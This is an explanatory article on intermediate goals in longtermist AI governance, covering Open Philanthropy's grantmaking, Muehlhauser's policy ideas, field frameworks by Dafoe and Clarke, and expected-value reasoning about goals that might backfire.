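# Intermediate goals in longtermist AI governance and expert views on whether they help or harm

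## Intermediate goals and why their sign matters

In AI governance, an intermediate goal is more specific than making artificial intelligence turn out well for humanity, but broader than a particular grant, bill or research project. Examples include more government attention to AI and stricter safety standards for AI companies. Between about 2020 and 2023, a small group of funders, researchers and policy staff tried to list these goals and work out which deserved money and effort. The group could not say whether achieving many of these goals would do good or harm.

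### Longtermism, transformative AI and AI governance

The group started from longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. People calling for long-term thinking about climate or poverty usually mean decades, perhaps a century, while longtermists mean thousands or even millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, recounts that he proposed the word in October 2017 for a more demanding view, that the very long-run effects of an action are the most important thing about it. He later renamed that view "strong longtermism" and kept "longtermism" for the milder one. The milder view, which also has critics, is enough to motivate everything discussed below.

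Much of the concern about AI is about existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but a permanent worldwide tyranny could also qualify. MacAskill points out that a person can want to reduce existential risk without being a longtermist, for instance because they think extinction is likely enough this century to threaten people now alive. Longtermism does, however, change how one judges a policy. A longtermist would consider a law that prevents injuries next year bad if it makes a later catastrophe sufficiently more likely.

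The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution. Its 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that the definition assumes no particular design and does not require human-like general intelligence. Narrow systems could qualify in a worst case, if Russia and the United States used them to automate parts of nuclear command and this caused an unintended nuclear war. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's vocabulary, groups the term with others based on social impact rather than engineering. It notes a drawback of the term, which is that people may be able to apply it with confidence only in retrospect, once the systems have spread through the economy. Anyone planning for transformative AI therefore has to choose goals before there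 is agreement that it has arrived.

AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape the social outcomes of AI. It includes companies' internal rules about when to release a model as well as government statutes. "Longtermist AI governance" is the part of this work that people do because of the very long-run stakes.

### What counts as an intermediate goal

The think tank Rethink Priorities gave the most explicit definition of "intermediate goal" when it surveyed specialists in late 2022. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines the term as "any goal for reducing extreme AI risk" that is "more specific and directly actionable than a high-level goal" such as reducing existential accident risk from AI, but "less specific and directly actionable than a particular intervention". An intervention is a particular action, such as a grant, a bill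 or a research project. For comparison, the survey gave two intermediate goals from global health and development, which were better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa.

In the malaria case, fewer deaths from malaria is the final outcome, a better vaccine is the intermediate goal, and paying for a late-stage clinical trial is an intervention. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported such trials for the R21 vaccine (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In an AI example with the same structure, the final outcome is a lower risk of existential catastrophe. The intermediate goal is wider awareness of how hard it is to gain high assurance in an advanced AI system, that is, well-founded confidence that it will behave safely. The intervention is a single piece of research on the problem, such as Andrew Lohn's 2020 work, which Open Philanthropy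 funded to raise this awareness.

The two cases differ in how well anyone can check whether achieving the intermediate goal serves the final one. Researchers can test a vaccine in a trial and count infections. No comparable trial exists for "wider awareness of assurance problems", because the outcome that matters is a catastrophe that may or may not happen, once, at an unknown date. Coefficient Giving makes a similar distinction within its own portfolio. It can track progress on lead poisoning by measuring the lead in people's blood, but for risks such as a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, it finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less informative and relies more on ranking intermediate goals by judgement. AI risk is like bioterrorism in this respect, so people rely most on intermediate goals in areas where they have the least evidence about the effects of achieving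 them.

In the survey, a goal "for reducing extreme AI risk" is one that somebody proposes for that purpose. The definition does not require that achieving the goal would reduce the risk, and it could not sensibly do so, because whether it would is in dispute.

A theory of victory is a high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI so that lasting good outcomes follow. It affects the choice of intermediate goals because the same goal can help one plan and undermine another. For example, a wide national lead in AI looks much more useful if the plan relies on one careful country developing transformative AI first than if it relies on a treaty between rivals. Strategic clarity is enough understanding of the situation to know which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Rethink Priorities described the shortage of strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the field and ran the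 survey as one attempt to reduce it.

### Four questions about a goal

Arguments about whether to pursue a goal often run together four questions that can have quite different answers.

1. Can people achieve it?
2. How much would it matter if they did?
3. Would achieving it help or harm?
4. Would one more dollar spent on it help or harm?

Philanthropists have established terms for achievability and stakes. Coefficient Giving compares causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money already goes to them) and tractability (how far additional funding can contribute to progress). None of these criteria explicitly covers whether a change would help or harm. This matters little for whole causes, because a cause is usually a problem that is clearly good to reduce, such as lead in children's blood. Coefficient Giving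 also treats the three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness, and an estimate of cost-effectiveness would count harms. The omission matters more for intermediate goals, because an intermediate goal is a change that someone expects to reduce a problem, and that expectation can be wrong.

One possible goal is to speed up AI development in general. Money and engineers can certainly help to do this, and the consequences could be enormous, but Open Philanthropy could not say whether they would be good or bad. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a fight over fixed shares, or faster AI development might leave too little time to build and test the safeguards that transformative AI needs. If the harm from lost time outweighs the benefit, the goal's achievability and high stakes become reasons to avoid it, because they mean that people could readily cause great harm by pursuing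 it.

Whether spending one more dollar on a goal would help is a separate question. A person may think a goal is good but further spending on it is bad, perhaps because a clumsy campaign would turn officials against the idea, or because a poorly drafted first law would block a better second one. The reverse is also possible. Someone who fears that very heavy regulation would drive developers abroad might still welcome a little more regulation than exists today. Extra money can also do almost nothing for a good goal if other funders already provide enough.

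The history of computer export controls shows that judging a policy only by its aim, even a defensible one, can miss problems with the rule used to pursue it. In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep powerful computers from its adversaries, under rules that initially defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary machines soon became much faster. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade while the controls grew steadily less effective, and that the controls may have harmed national security by holding back the American technology industry. The review calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which a rule targets a measurable proxy that drifts away from the rule's purpose.

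These distinctions affect how to read opinions about AI goals. Rethink Priorities asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each goal, which is closest to the question about one more dollar. A respondent could be unenthusiastic because the goal seemed harmful, hopeless, or already well funded.

### Sign, sign uncertainty and mixed-sign goals

The sign of a goal is whether achieving it makes the long-run outcome better (positive) or worse (negative). Sign uncertainty means not knowing which. Open Philanthropy used the phrase for its doubts about faster AI development and about tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might favour AI development in states with lower safety standards. It distinguished this from doubt about whether a goal is tractable. Achieving a goal with a negative sign leaves the world worse off than if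 the funder had done nothing, while pursuing an unreachable goal mostly wastes money and time.

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, often argue that a few interventions do vastly more good than the rest. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) reply in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the same arguments can support the claim that some counterproductive interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than merely ineffective ones. They argue by parity rather than by counting cases, so the paper doesn't show how common such interventions are. But it does make it hard to justify counting the large upsides while treating zero as the worst that can happen, even when everyone involved means well.

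In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) make a related argument that is not specific to AI. They accept MacAskill's observation that people sometimes benefit others as an end but rarely harm them as an end. They answer that harming is practically easier than benefiting, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad than good. The argument is weaker for effects that a funder has studied and chosen. But a policy meant to influence the world decades from now will have many effects that nobody chose, and on this view good intentions give little reason to expect those effects to be good.

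A goal is mixed-sign if there are substantial routes from achieving it to both benefit and harm, whatever its expected value. Tighter regulation, for example, could lead companies under the new rules to test their systems more thoroughly, but it could also push some development to places with weaker rules. If both happen, the sign depends on which effect is larger.

Sign uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether a goal would help or harm overall, and it can exist whether or not the goal is mixed-sign, meaning that it works in ways that both help and harm. A drug that cures most patients and injures a few is mixed-sign, but after large trials doctors may have no doubt about its overall effect. A newcomer to AI governance may have no idea whether some technical standard would help, even if the standard has only one sizable effect. In AI governance, mixed-sign goals and sign uncertainty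 tend to go together because the field has nothing like large trials.

A mixed-sign goal can also be well worth pursuing. Its expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and is positive when the weighted benefits exceed the weighted harms. Open Philanthropy pointed out that a grant with a real chance of doing serious harm can still be positive in expectation, though it is worth less than an otherwise identical grant without that chance. A grant that is good on balance can still fall below the funding bar, the least expected benefit per dollar that a funder accepts, and lose out to other uses of the money. Deciding whether to pursue a goal that might backfire therefore requires asking how likely and how severe the harms are.

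### Who was asking

Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, was a major funder of this work. It began funding AI safety in 2015, largely with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its grants went to research groups such as GovAI, then based at Oxford, and to CSET, a Georgetown University centre that advises policymakers on security and emerging technology. In 2020 it said that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus on transformative AI. It thought this was understandable because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizons and might be impossible to forecast even in outline.

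Rethink Priorities belonged to the same circle. Open Philanthropy commissioned its survey, and Rethink Priorities approached 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance. That is a small pool for judging the direction of entire policy agendas. Because the organisers selected people for their familiarity with longtermist work, the group probably shared more assumptions with one another than with AI policy specialists at large. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had reached it independently.

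## How funders and researchers broke AI governance into goals

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, opened his December 2020 account of that work with a success from nuclear security. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a study of what might become of its more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the study, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and then drafted a bill with their staff. By 2013, according to Open Philanthropy, the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

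Muehlhauser used the story only to show that technology governance can achieve a lot, and he warned readers not to infer that AI risks resemble unsecured warheads. Choosing a goal was also easier for the senators, because they had little reason to fear that securing warheads would backfire, while Open Philanthropy could be similarly confident about very few goals in AI.

### Making grants without a list of goals

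In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that its expectations about "flow-through effects", meaning how achieving a goal would eventually affect the outcome of transformative AI, were still changing too much as it learned more. It had also often set goals aside because it was unsure whether they would do good or harm. It therefore concentrated on four kinds of grant that it could justify without a full list.

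Some of the money went to research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would be good to achieve. Muehlhauser gave GovAI as an example. Open Philanthropy also funded work toward the few goals it already thought were positive, mainly better assurance methods and wider awareness of the assurance problem. This included research by Lohn and work by Michèle Flournoy and colleagues.

Field-building grants, meant to bring capable people into AI governance, paid for scholarships and for career advice from the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy also paid for training and advice for governments and companies, for instance through CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran AI seminars for congressional and executive-branch staff. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, 17 of them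 in 2020.

Only the assurance grants required Open Philanthropy to judge whether a particular goal would help or harm. Funding research postponed that judgement, and funding field-building and advice left it to people who might know more later. This lowers the risk of backing a bad goal but doesn't remove it, since a well-trained official can still champion a harmful policy. Muehlhauser said that analyses of semiconductor supply chains and writing on how rivals could compete in AI without causing accidents, among other work, had probably improved the odds of a good outcome. He added that each had presumably helped by a very small amount, and that some doubt typically remained about whether such work helped or harmed.

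### Three bottlenecks

In July 2021 Muehlhauser posted *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, a franker account for effective altruists that gave his own views rather than Open Philanthropy's. He wrote that his team had struggled to find enough grants above its funding bar to spend money as fast as it wanted, and he blamed three bottlenecks.

One constraint was a shortage of people. Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people would call themselves primarily longtermist, and far fewer of them had the skills and interests that AI governance needs. So most of his grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy with longtermism and perhaps had never heard of it.

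That would have mattered less if Muehlhauser had known what to ask them to do. A security analyst, for example, can work on protecting AI systems from theft without having a view about the long-term future. But he thought the field also lacked the strategic clarity to know which intermediate goals were worth funding, or even which were better than doing nothing.

The remaining bottleneck was the difficulty of paying outsiders to do this research. He found it hard to define projects that would show which goals were worth pursuing from a longtermist perspective but that someone without that perspective could carry out. In a minority of cases, the problem was that the research might spread dangerous information. More often, it was that people approach a question differently depending on whether they have the very long run in mind.

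More money alone would not have removed any of these bottlenecks, and each one made the others harder to get around. With clear goals, Open Philanthropy could have paid outsiders to pursue them. With more longtermist researchers, it could have paid them to look for goals, and with well-defined questions, it could have hired outsiders to do that research.

Drawing on hundreds of hours of discussion with other "veterans" of the field, Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus" on which intermediate goals were net-positive. The veterans also disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress would lower existential risk, and whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with roughly current methods. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because the field had more veterans and so more views. Longtermists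 working on pandemics had found it easier to agree on strategy.

This is one person's summary of private conversations, so outsiders cannot check it. But Muehlhauser was well placed to hear the range of opinion, and he had a reason to look for agreement, because agreed goals would have given him more to fund. Open Philanthropy was willing to spend large sums on a disputed goal if it understood the situation well enough, but he took the disagreement as a sign that nobody yet understood it that well.

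### Building skills while waiting

Because Muehlhauser thought people could not yet tell which goals were good, he advised them to choose projects and jobs partly for what they would learn and the skills they would gain. He suggested building credibility over years of dedicated service in places that might later matter, while continuing to study the strategic questions. People who did this would be in a position to act on the goals once they became clearer.

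He had in mind a period he called "AI crunch time", when people would make the decisions that most affected how transformative AI turned out. If such a period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between two and 15 years. He expected many of the key decisions to be made by technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, by technology companies with very large amounts of computing power, and possibly by a few semiconductor firms.

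He discouraged people who wanted to work directly on strategic clarity. Several researchers, including him, had tried for years without making it much clearer which goals were robustly good. He recommended that newcomers first study widely, talk at length with veterans and work inside a government or a leading AI company. Alternatively, they could take on a narrow question that someone with that experience had already identified as useful.

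The plan works only if people become clearer about what to do before the decisive moment. Someone who spends ten years gaining influence may still be no surer how to use it when that moment comes. The plan also favours people who can wait, since anyone who expected transformative AI soon would have had to act on much weaker evidence about which goals were good.

### Had anyone really tried?

A reader who had helped governments with long-term decision-making commented on the post that the work Muehlhauser called very hard seemed highly neglected and reasonably tractable. The reader argued that any serious attempt would have left visible traces. Planners in other fields list plausible goals, map possible near-term futures, test their assumptions and run tabletop exercises. The reader had seen very little of this in longtermist AI governance, and staff at several of the field's research organisations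 had told them that this kind of policy research was not happening.

The reader also proposed their own goal, which was that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions at a critical moment. From it they derived policies such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software, and expert-led regulation that sets outcomes. They said deriving these policies had not been difficult, and that they would be surprised if longtermists who looked into it disagreed.

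Muehlhauser agreed that little such work was under way at any given time. But people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years, and it had usually failed to convince anyone not already sympathetic to its conclusions. People disagreed even about the goal of making governments generally smarter about AI policy. Some thought it would do harm, while others thought it would not be important or decisive enough. The reader answered that "smarter" was too narrow, since officials also need good incentives and the room to act.

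Each of them was partly right. Muehlhauser concedes much of the charge of neglect in his reply, and even good private work cannot build public agreement if few people can read it. Failing to persuade colleagues also does not show that an analysis was wrong. But the reader's goal attracts agreement largely because it leaves the hard choices for later. Almost anyone can support good decisions at a critical moment while disagreeing about whether a good decision would speed AI up, slow it down or hand it to a particular government. Whether a broad goal like this helps or harms may be clearer than for a specific one, but it gives funders less guidance on what to support.

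### Dafoe's theory of impact and Clarke's map of the field

Researchers were meanwhile producing their own accounts of how work on AI governance might do good. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020) was among the most influential. Allan Dafoe, who then led GovAI, focused on the decisions people make about AI and the institutions that would help them decide well. He started from the premise that researchers were highly uncertain about the technical and geopolitical nature of the problem, as he wrote in GovAI's annual report for 2020.

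Many longtermists approach the field from what Dafoe called the superintelligence perspective, which centres on AI systems far more capable than people. Dafoe took that possibility seriously, but GovAI's *AI Governance*, a summary of his essay, notes that he differed from some other longtermists in also stressing preparation for more conventional paths of AI development. He wanted people from separate policy areas to work together because those areas affect one another. For instance, competition law for AI companies both shapes and is shaped by rivalry between great powers.

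Dafoe's scheme focuses on building capacity rather than listing goals. In his "asset-decision" model, researchers build up assets, such as expertise and trusted advisers, that can improve important decisions when they arise. In his field-building model, research is valuable partly because it trains people and draws them into the subject. GovAI's output in 2020 was broad, as one would expect from this approach. Nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators produced two major reports, 15 academic publications and a syllabus, among other things, on topics from antitrust and national security to corporate intellectual property.

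This suits a field that doesn't know which problem it will face. It also means that Dafoe's model cannot settle whether to support, say, a licensing law. The model only gives a reason to have knowledgeable people available to judge the law when it comes up for debate.

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke 2022) started instead from the work people were already doing and arranged it along a spectrum from foundational to applied. Strategy research, at the foundational end, looks for good high-level goals, and tactics research looks for plans to achieve them. Further along, policy developers turn the plans into concrete policies, advocates press for their adoption, and civil servants and others implement them. Clarke placed field-building outside the spectrum because it adds people to the work without directly helping to solve the problem.

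A strategist might conclude that the world would be safer if nobody could steal the most capable AI models. A tactics researcher might then judge that the best way to prevent theft is to legally require American companies to protect those models. A policy developer would draft the security standard, an advocate would brief legislators, and officials would write and enforce the rules. Clarke added that the later stages should also influence the earlier ones, with researchers asking early on whether their findings could lead to a politically feasible proposal.

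The scheme divides the work into stages, which makes it easier to see where people are missing. Clarke guessed that only about 60 researchers worked on AI governance out of concern for its very long-run effects, which leaves few for any one stage. The scheme also helps show where mistakes about whether a goal helps or harms arise. If the strategist has chosen a harmful goal, everyone at later stages makes things worse by doing their job well. Skill at passing laws doesn't especially help an advocate notice that a law rests on a mistaken strategic judgement.

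*Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review, similarly sorts the field into work that clarifies the problem, identifies options, or recommends priorities and policies. It calls the facts that determine which interventions would help "strategic parameters". These include how soon advanced AI arrives, how difficult alignment is, who builds the systems and when governance is likely to work. People who disagree about these parameters tend to favour different approaches, which fits Muehlhauser's experience that private analyses convinced only people who were already sympathetic. The review found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals. It estimated that it captured at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of its questions, because much important material was unpublished.

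### Working back from an end state, or forward from policies

Planners can identify intermediate goals in broadly two ways. They can describe a world in which transformative AI has gone well and work back to what must have happened first, or they can start from policies that governments and companies could adopt and ask which would lower the risk. Clarke's sequence from strategy to implementation follows the first approach. Muehlhauser's critic also used it, working back from capable decision-makers at a critical moment to rules for military procurement.

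Working back helps planners choose goals that fit together. A planner with an end state in mind can notice that two attractive policies undermine each other, or that a popular one contributes nothing. Working back can also reveal goals for which no policy exists yet. But every step back relies on a forecast, and a planner who is 80 per cent confident in each of four independent steps can be only about 41 per cent confident in all four together. People who imagine different end states will also derive different goals, and may never find out that they disagree about the end state.

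Someone who starts from policies can check more, such as what a licensing law would cost, who would enforce it and how similar laws have worked in other industries. People with different views of the distant future may still agree that a particular rule is sensible. But this method limits the choice to what current politics and experts offer, and it can favour policies that are easy to describe over ones that matter.

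Starting from policies still requires answers to strategic questions. Anyone who claims that licensing would lower existential risk needs some view of how a catastrophe could happen and whether companies that obtain licences would be safer than those that do not. A planner who works backward from a final goal has to state these assumptions at the start, where others can criticise them, while a planner who starts from a list of policies can more easily leave them out.

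### Twelve tentative ideas

The field's most prominent funder published a list of policies in April 2023, though not as an official position. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled saying earlier that it was difficult to know which goals would clearly help. He wrote that much had changed since then, and listed policies he now tentatively thought would reduce existential risk in expectation. Most concerned "frontier" models, meaning highly general models above some threshold of capability or, more simply, of computing power used in training. His example of a threshold was the amount of computing power that $1 billion could buy at the time. He listed the ideas in no particular order; the table groups them by main aim.

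| Main aim | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Limit the spread of dangerous models | Export controls on frontier models; information security requirements; funding for defensive security research |
| Let the government see and control large-scale development | Security features on cutting-edge chips; tracking of those chips and licences for large clusters; licences to develop frontier models; incident reporting |
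| Get developers to find and fix safety problems | Safety tests, including some by independent auditors; funding for specific kinds of alignment, interpretability and evaluation research; a narrow antitrust exemption for work on safety and security; clearer liability for harm |
| Stop dangerous development quickly | Means of rapidly shutting down large clusters and training runs |

Some of the ideas depend on others. Muehlhauser thought the government would find it hard to enforce information security requirements without a licensing system for frontier models. Developers could also evade much of the rest by using undeclared computers if there were no record of where advanced chips are. A legislator who picked only one or two items from the list might therefore get far less benefit than the full set would bring.

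Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas on his list had received enough scrutiny, and that many could turn out to be net-negative on further analysis or in practice, even if his picture of the strategic situation was right. He said none was ready to implement immediately, although experts had begun to draft details for most of them. All had complicated pros and cons, he wrote, with experts on both sides. He left out most of his reasoning and said that the post should not convince anyone. He published it because many people had asked him for ideas after recent advances in AI.

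He disclosed that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, without shares or pay, and stressed that he was speaking for neither Anthropic nor Open Philanthropy. A day after publication he added that he thought the United States generally over-regulates. But he favoured ambitious regulation of AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

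He also warned about ideas that look harmless. For example, he pointed out that government funding for alignment research can widen the gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them if the funder specifies the research too loosely.

He deliberately left out some ideas, including measures to boost American AI, such as subsidies for chip factories and AI research. A year earlier he had weakly favoured these measures, but by 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because he thought they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He said more analysis could change his mind again. He suspected that a national research cloud, which would give more researchers access to computing power, was unhelpful for similar reasons. He thought global regulation was necessary but had seen no proposal for a new treaty or institution that he expected to be both feasible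 and effective.

He had also not prioritised laws whose only benefit would be to slow AI, such as a ruling that copyright's "fair use" exception does not cover training data. Some of these might give people useful extra time. But he cared more about being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period than about slowing it in 2023, and most of his twelve ideas would help create that ability.

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on an economics blog, reproduced the list and objected strongly to the required security features on chips, which it said looked like a step towards total surveillance of computing and would drive a lot of activity underground. If that prediction were right, a policy meant to show the government what developers were doing would leave it seeing less. Muehlhauser's post did not contain enough reasoning to settle the matter.

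It is also hard to tell from the list how much strategic clarity the field had gained since 2021. Muehlhauser had become willing to name policies, but he published no new evidence about their effects and did not claim that the veterans now agreed. Part of what had changed was that policymakers were asking for ideas, and a funder who waited for certainty would have had none to offer.

### What Coefficient Giving funds now

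Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, no longer relies mainly on finding out which goals are good before it funds work on policies. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, invited work in six areas:

- technical tools for governance, such as model evaluations and security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model);
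- government policy proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement;
- practices that leading AI companies could adopt voluntarily or under legal duty, such as third-party audits and commitments to act if a model passes a "red line";
- international agreements and cooperation between major states;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis of how AI might develop and what could go wrong.

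Coefficient Giving had run the same call in 2025 under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy. Several of the call's examples, including audits, incident reporting, liability and antitrust, had appeared in Muehlhauser's list two years earlier. The funder considered only work likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. It typically preferred to give new grantees between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, then decide on renewal with more evidence.

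In its call, Coefficient Giving considered possible harm project by project, asking whether applicants had identified the main ways their project could fail or do damage, and whether they could tell the serious risks from the trivial ones. It did not require projects to be risk-free. It was also willing to fund research that argued against a policy, for instance by showing that it would be unfeasible or unwise to implement. This is a sensible safeguard because a funder's favourite proposals could turn out to be harmful, though applicants who hope for future grants have some reason to soften their criticism of those proposals.

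Coefficient Giving has since moved staff from this open call to finding and filling gaps itself. In July 2026 it announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* that Watney, co-founder of a think tank devoted to faster scientific and technological progress, would oversee its work on American AI policy. Its recruitment notice *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* lists the new team's aims as building institutional capacity, supporting lasting cross-party coalitions and strengthening the organisations best placed to shape how AI develops. These aims resemble the field-building of 2020 more than the specific rules of 2023, and they do not specify which laws the coalitions should support.

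A separate AI Governance and Policy team funds work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Samantha Wright has been its programme officer for strategic communications since June 2026. Another group plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, so advice to spend many years building credibility before acting is of little use to it. Its staff include Ben Goldhaber, who works on how AI companies govern themselves.

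Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its 2026 update *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The figures don't show how much went to governance. One of the larger grants, $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI, pays for public data on the trajectory of AI. That is close to the first use for research money that Muehlhauser described in 2020, and he was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the grant.

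In the same update, Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by one of its staff, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but have very few advisers to vet the opportunities. Both documents are partly job advertisements, so their writers have reason to stress the shortage of staff. Still, the problem they describe differs from Muehlhauser's in 2021, when he could not find enough good grants, partly because he could not tell which goals were good. Coefficient Giving now has more promising proposals than its staff can assess. It also still lists "strategic clarity" as something it wants researchers to improve, and because decisions are faster and grants are larger, a mistake about whether a goal helps or harms would do more damage than in 2020.

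## What uncertainty about sign does to expected value

A grant that could backfire is worth less than its hoped-for benefit suggests, even if it is more likely to succeed. In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its grants, Muehlhauser illustrated this with two imaginary $1 million grants. The first has a 60% chance of doing roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000.

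The second grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but it also has a 20% chance of destroying 100 units and a 40% chance of doing nothing. It is twice as likely to help as to harm, but the possible harm halves its expected value to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units and doubles the cost per unit to $50,000.

Muehlhauser noted that this was just normal cost-benefit analysis. He spelled it out because he had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as grants for technical AI alignment research.

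### The general form and the funding bar

The calculation behind both grants is:

EV = pG − qH

Here EV is the expected value, p is the probability that the grant does good, G is the amount of good, q is the probability that it does harm, and H is the amount of harm, written as a positive number. The remaining probability, 1 − p − q, is the chance that the grant has no effect.

Suppose a funder will pay at most $40,000 per expected unit, a figure chosen only for illustration. A $1 million grant then has to produce at least 25 expected units, because the funder could get that much by spending the money elsewhere. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a chance q of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value is 40 − 100q, which is at least 25 only if q is at most 15%. Muehlhauser's second grant has a 20% chance of harm, so the funder should turn it down even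 though it would do good in expectation.

The first two rows of the table are Muehlhauser's grants, and the others vary his figures.

| Chance of gaining 100 units | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected value | Cost per expected unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | none | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 100 | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 15% | 100 | 25 | $40,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 300 | −20 | none: harmful on balance |
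| 60% | 20% | 100 | 40 | $25,000 |

If the possible harm is 300 units instead of 100, the second grant is worse than doing nothing, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm. The last row shows that a real chance of harm does not necessarily rule out a grant. A grant with a 60% chance of success and a 20% risk of serious harm has the same expected value as Muehlhauser's first grant, which carries no risk of harm.

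The result is most fragile when good and harm are almost equally likely. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks this is true of his own work on AI safety. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a forum post, quotes his view that the odds of doing good are "worse than 51/49", although he still considers the work worth doing. At exactly 51 to 49, with 100 units at stake either way, a $1 million grant would produce two expected units at $500,000 each. It would meet the $40,000 bar only if at least 1,250 units were at stake. But if the true odds were 49 to 51, a grant with 1,250 units at stake would have an expected value of −25 units. Longtermists believe they face very large stakes, which can justify acting on a thin margin but also mean that a small error about the odds could do great harm.

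### What it is worth to learn the sign

If research could reveal beforehand how Muehlhauser's second grant would turn out, the funder would make the grant only when it was going to succeed, and the expected benefit would rise from 20 units to 40. Ruling out the harmful cases would be enough to gain the extra 20 units, so the researchers would not have to distinguish cases where the grant would succeed from cases where it would have no effect. This is a good reason to pay for research on which goals would help, as Open Philanthropy did, before paying people to pursue them.

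The research is also valuable to a funder that would otherwise reject the grant. With a bar of $40,000 per unit, the funder would spend the $1 million elsewhere and get 25 units. If it could learn whether the grant was harmful, it would make the grant in the 80% of cases where it was not and spend the money elsewhere in the other 20%. That gives 40 + 5 = 45 expected units. At the funder's bar, the additional 20 units are worth $800,000.

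Real researchers make mistakes, and their advice loses value quickly as they make more. If they are right 80% of the time about whether the grant is harmful, their advice is worth 11 units, or $440,000. At 60% it is worth two units, or $80,000. At 55% it is worth nothing, because the funder would do better to spend the money elsewhere whatever the researchers concluded.

Muehlhauser reported in 2021 that several people had worked on strategic clarity for years with little success, which suggests that advice about AI goals may be near the bottom of this range. However, an answer about a goal applies to every later grant that serves it. A funder planning to spend $100 million on one goal could justify paying for research that would be too expensive if it informed only a single $1 million grant.

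### Long shots when harms can be extreme

Open Philanthropy called its general approach "hits-based giving", meaning that a few enormous successes make up for many failures. In a 2016 post, it said it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. For example, it considered a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths equal to one with a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

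In that example, failure wastes only the money. Suppose the long shot also had a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, leaving an 85% chance of no effect. Its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 250. If the chance of causing those deaths were 10%, the expected value would be zero.

In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that some well-meant projects do enormous harm, which bears directly on long shots like these. Benefits or harms have a "heavy tail" if extreme cases are common enough to account for much of the total. Kokotajlo and Oprea give several reasons, besides examples of past disasters, to expect a heavy tail of harms as well as benefits.

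One reason is crowding out. Someone who takes on a hugely important project may displace a more competent person who would have succeeded, and the harm is then as large as the hoped-for benefit. If such a harm is less likely than a success of the same size, crowding out alone lowers the project's expected value but doesn't make it negative.

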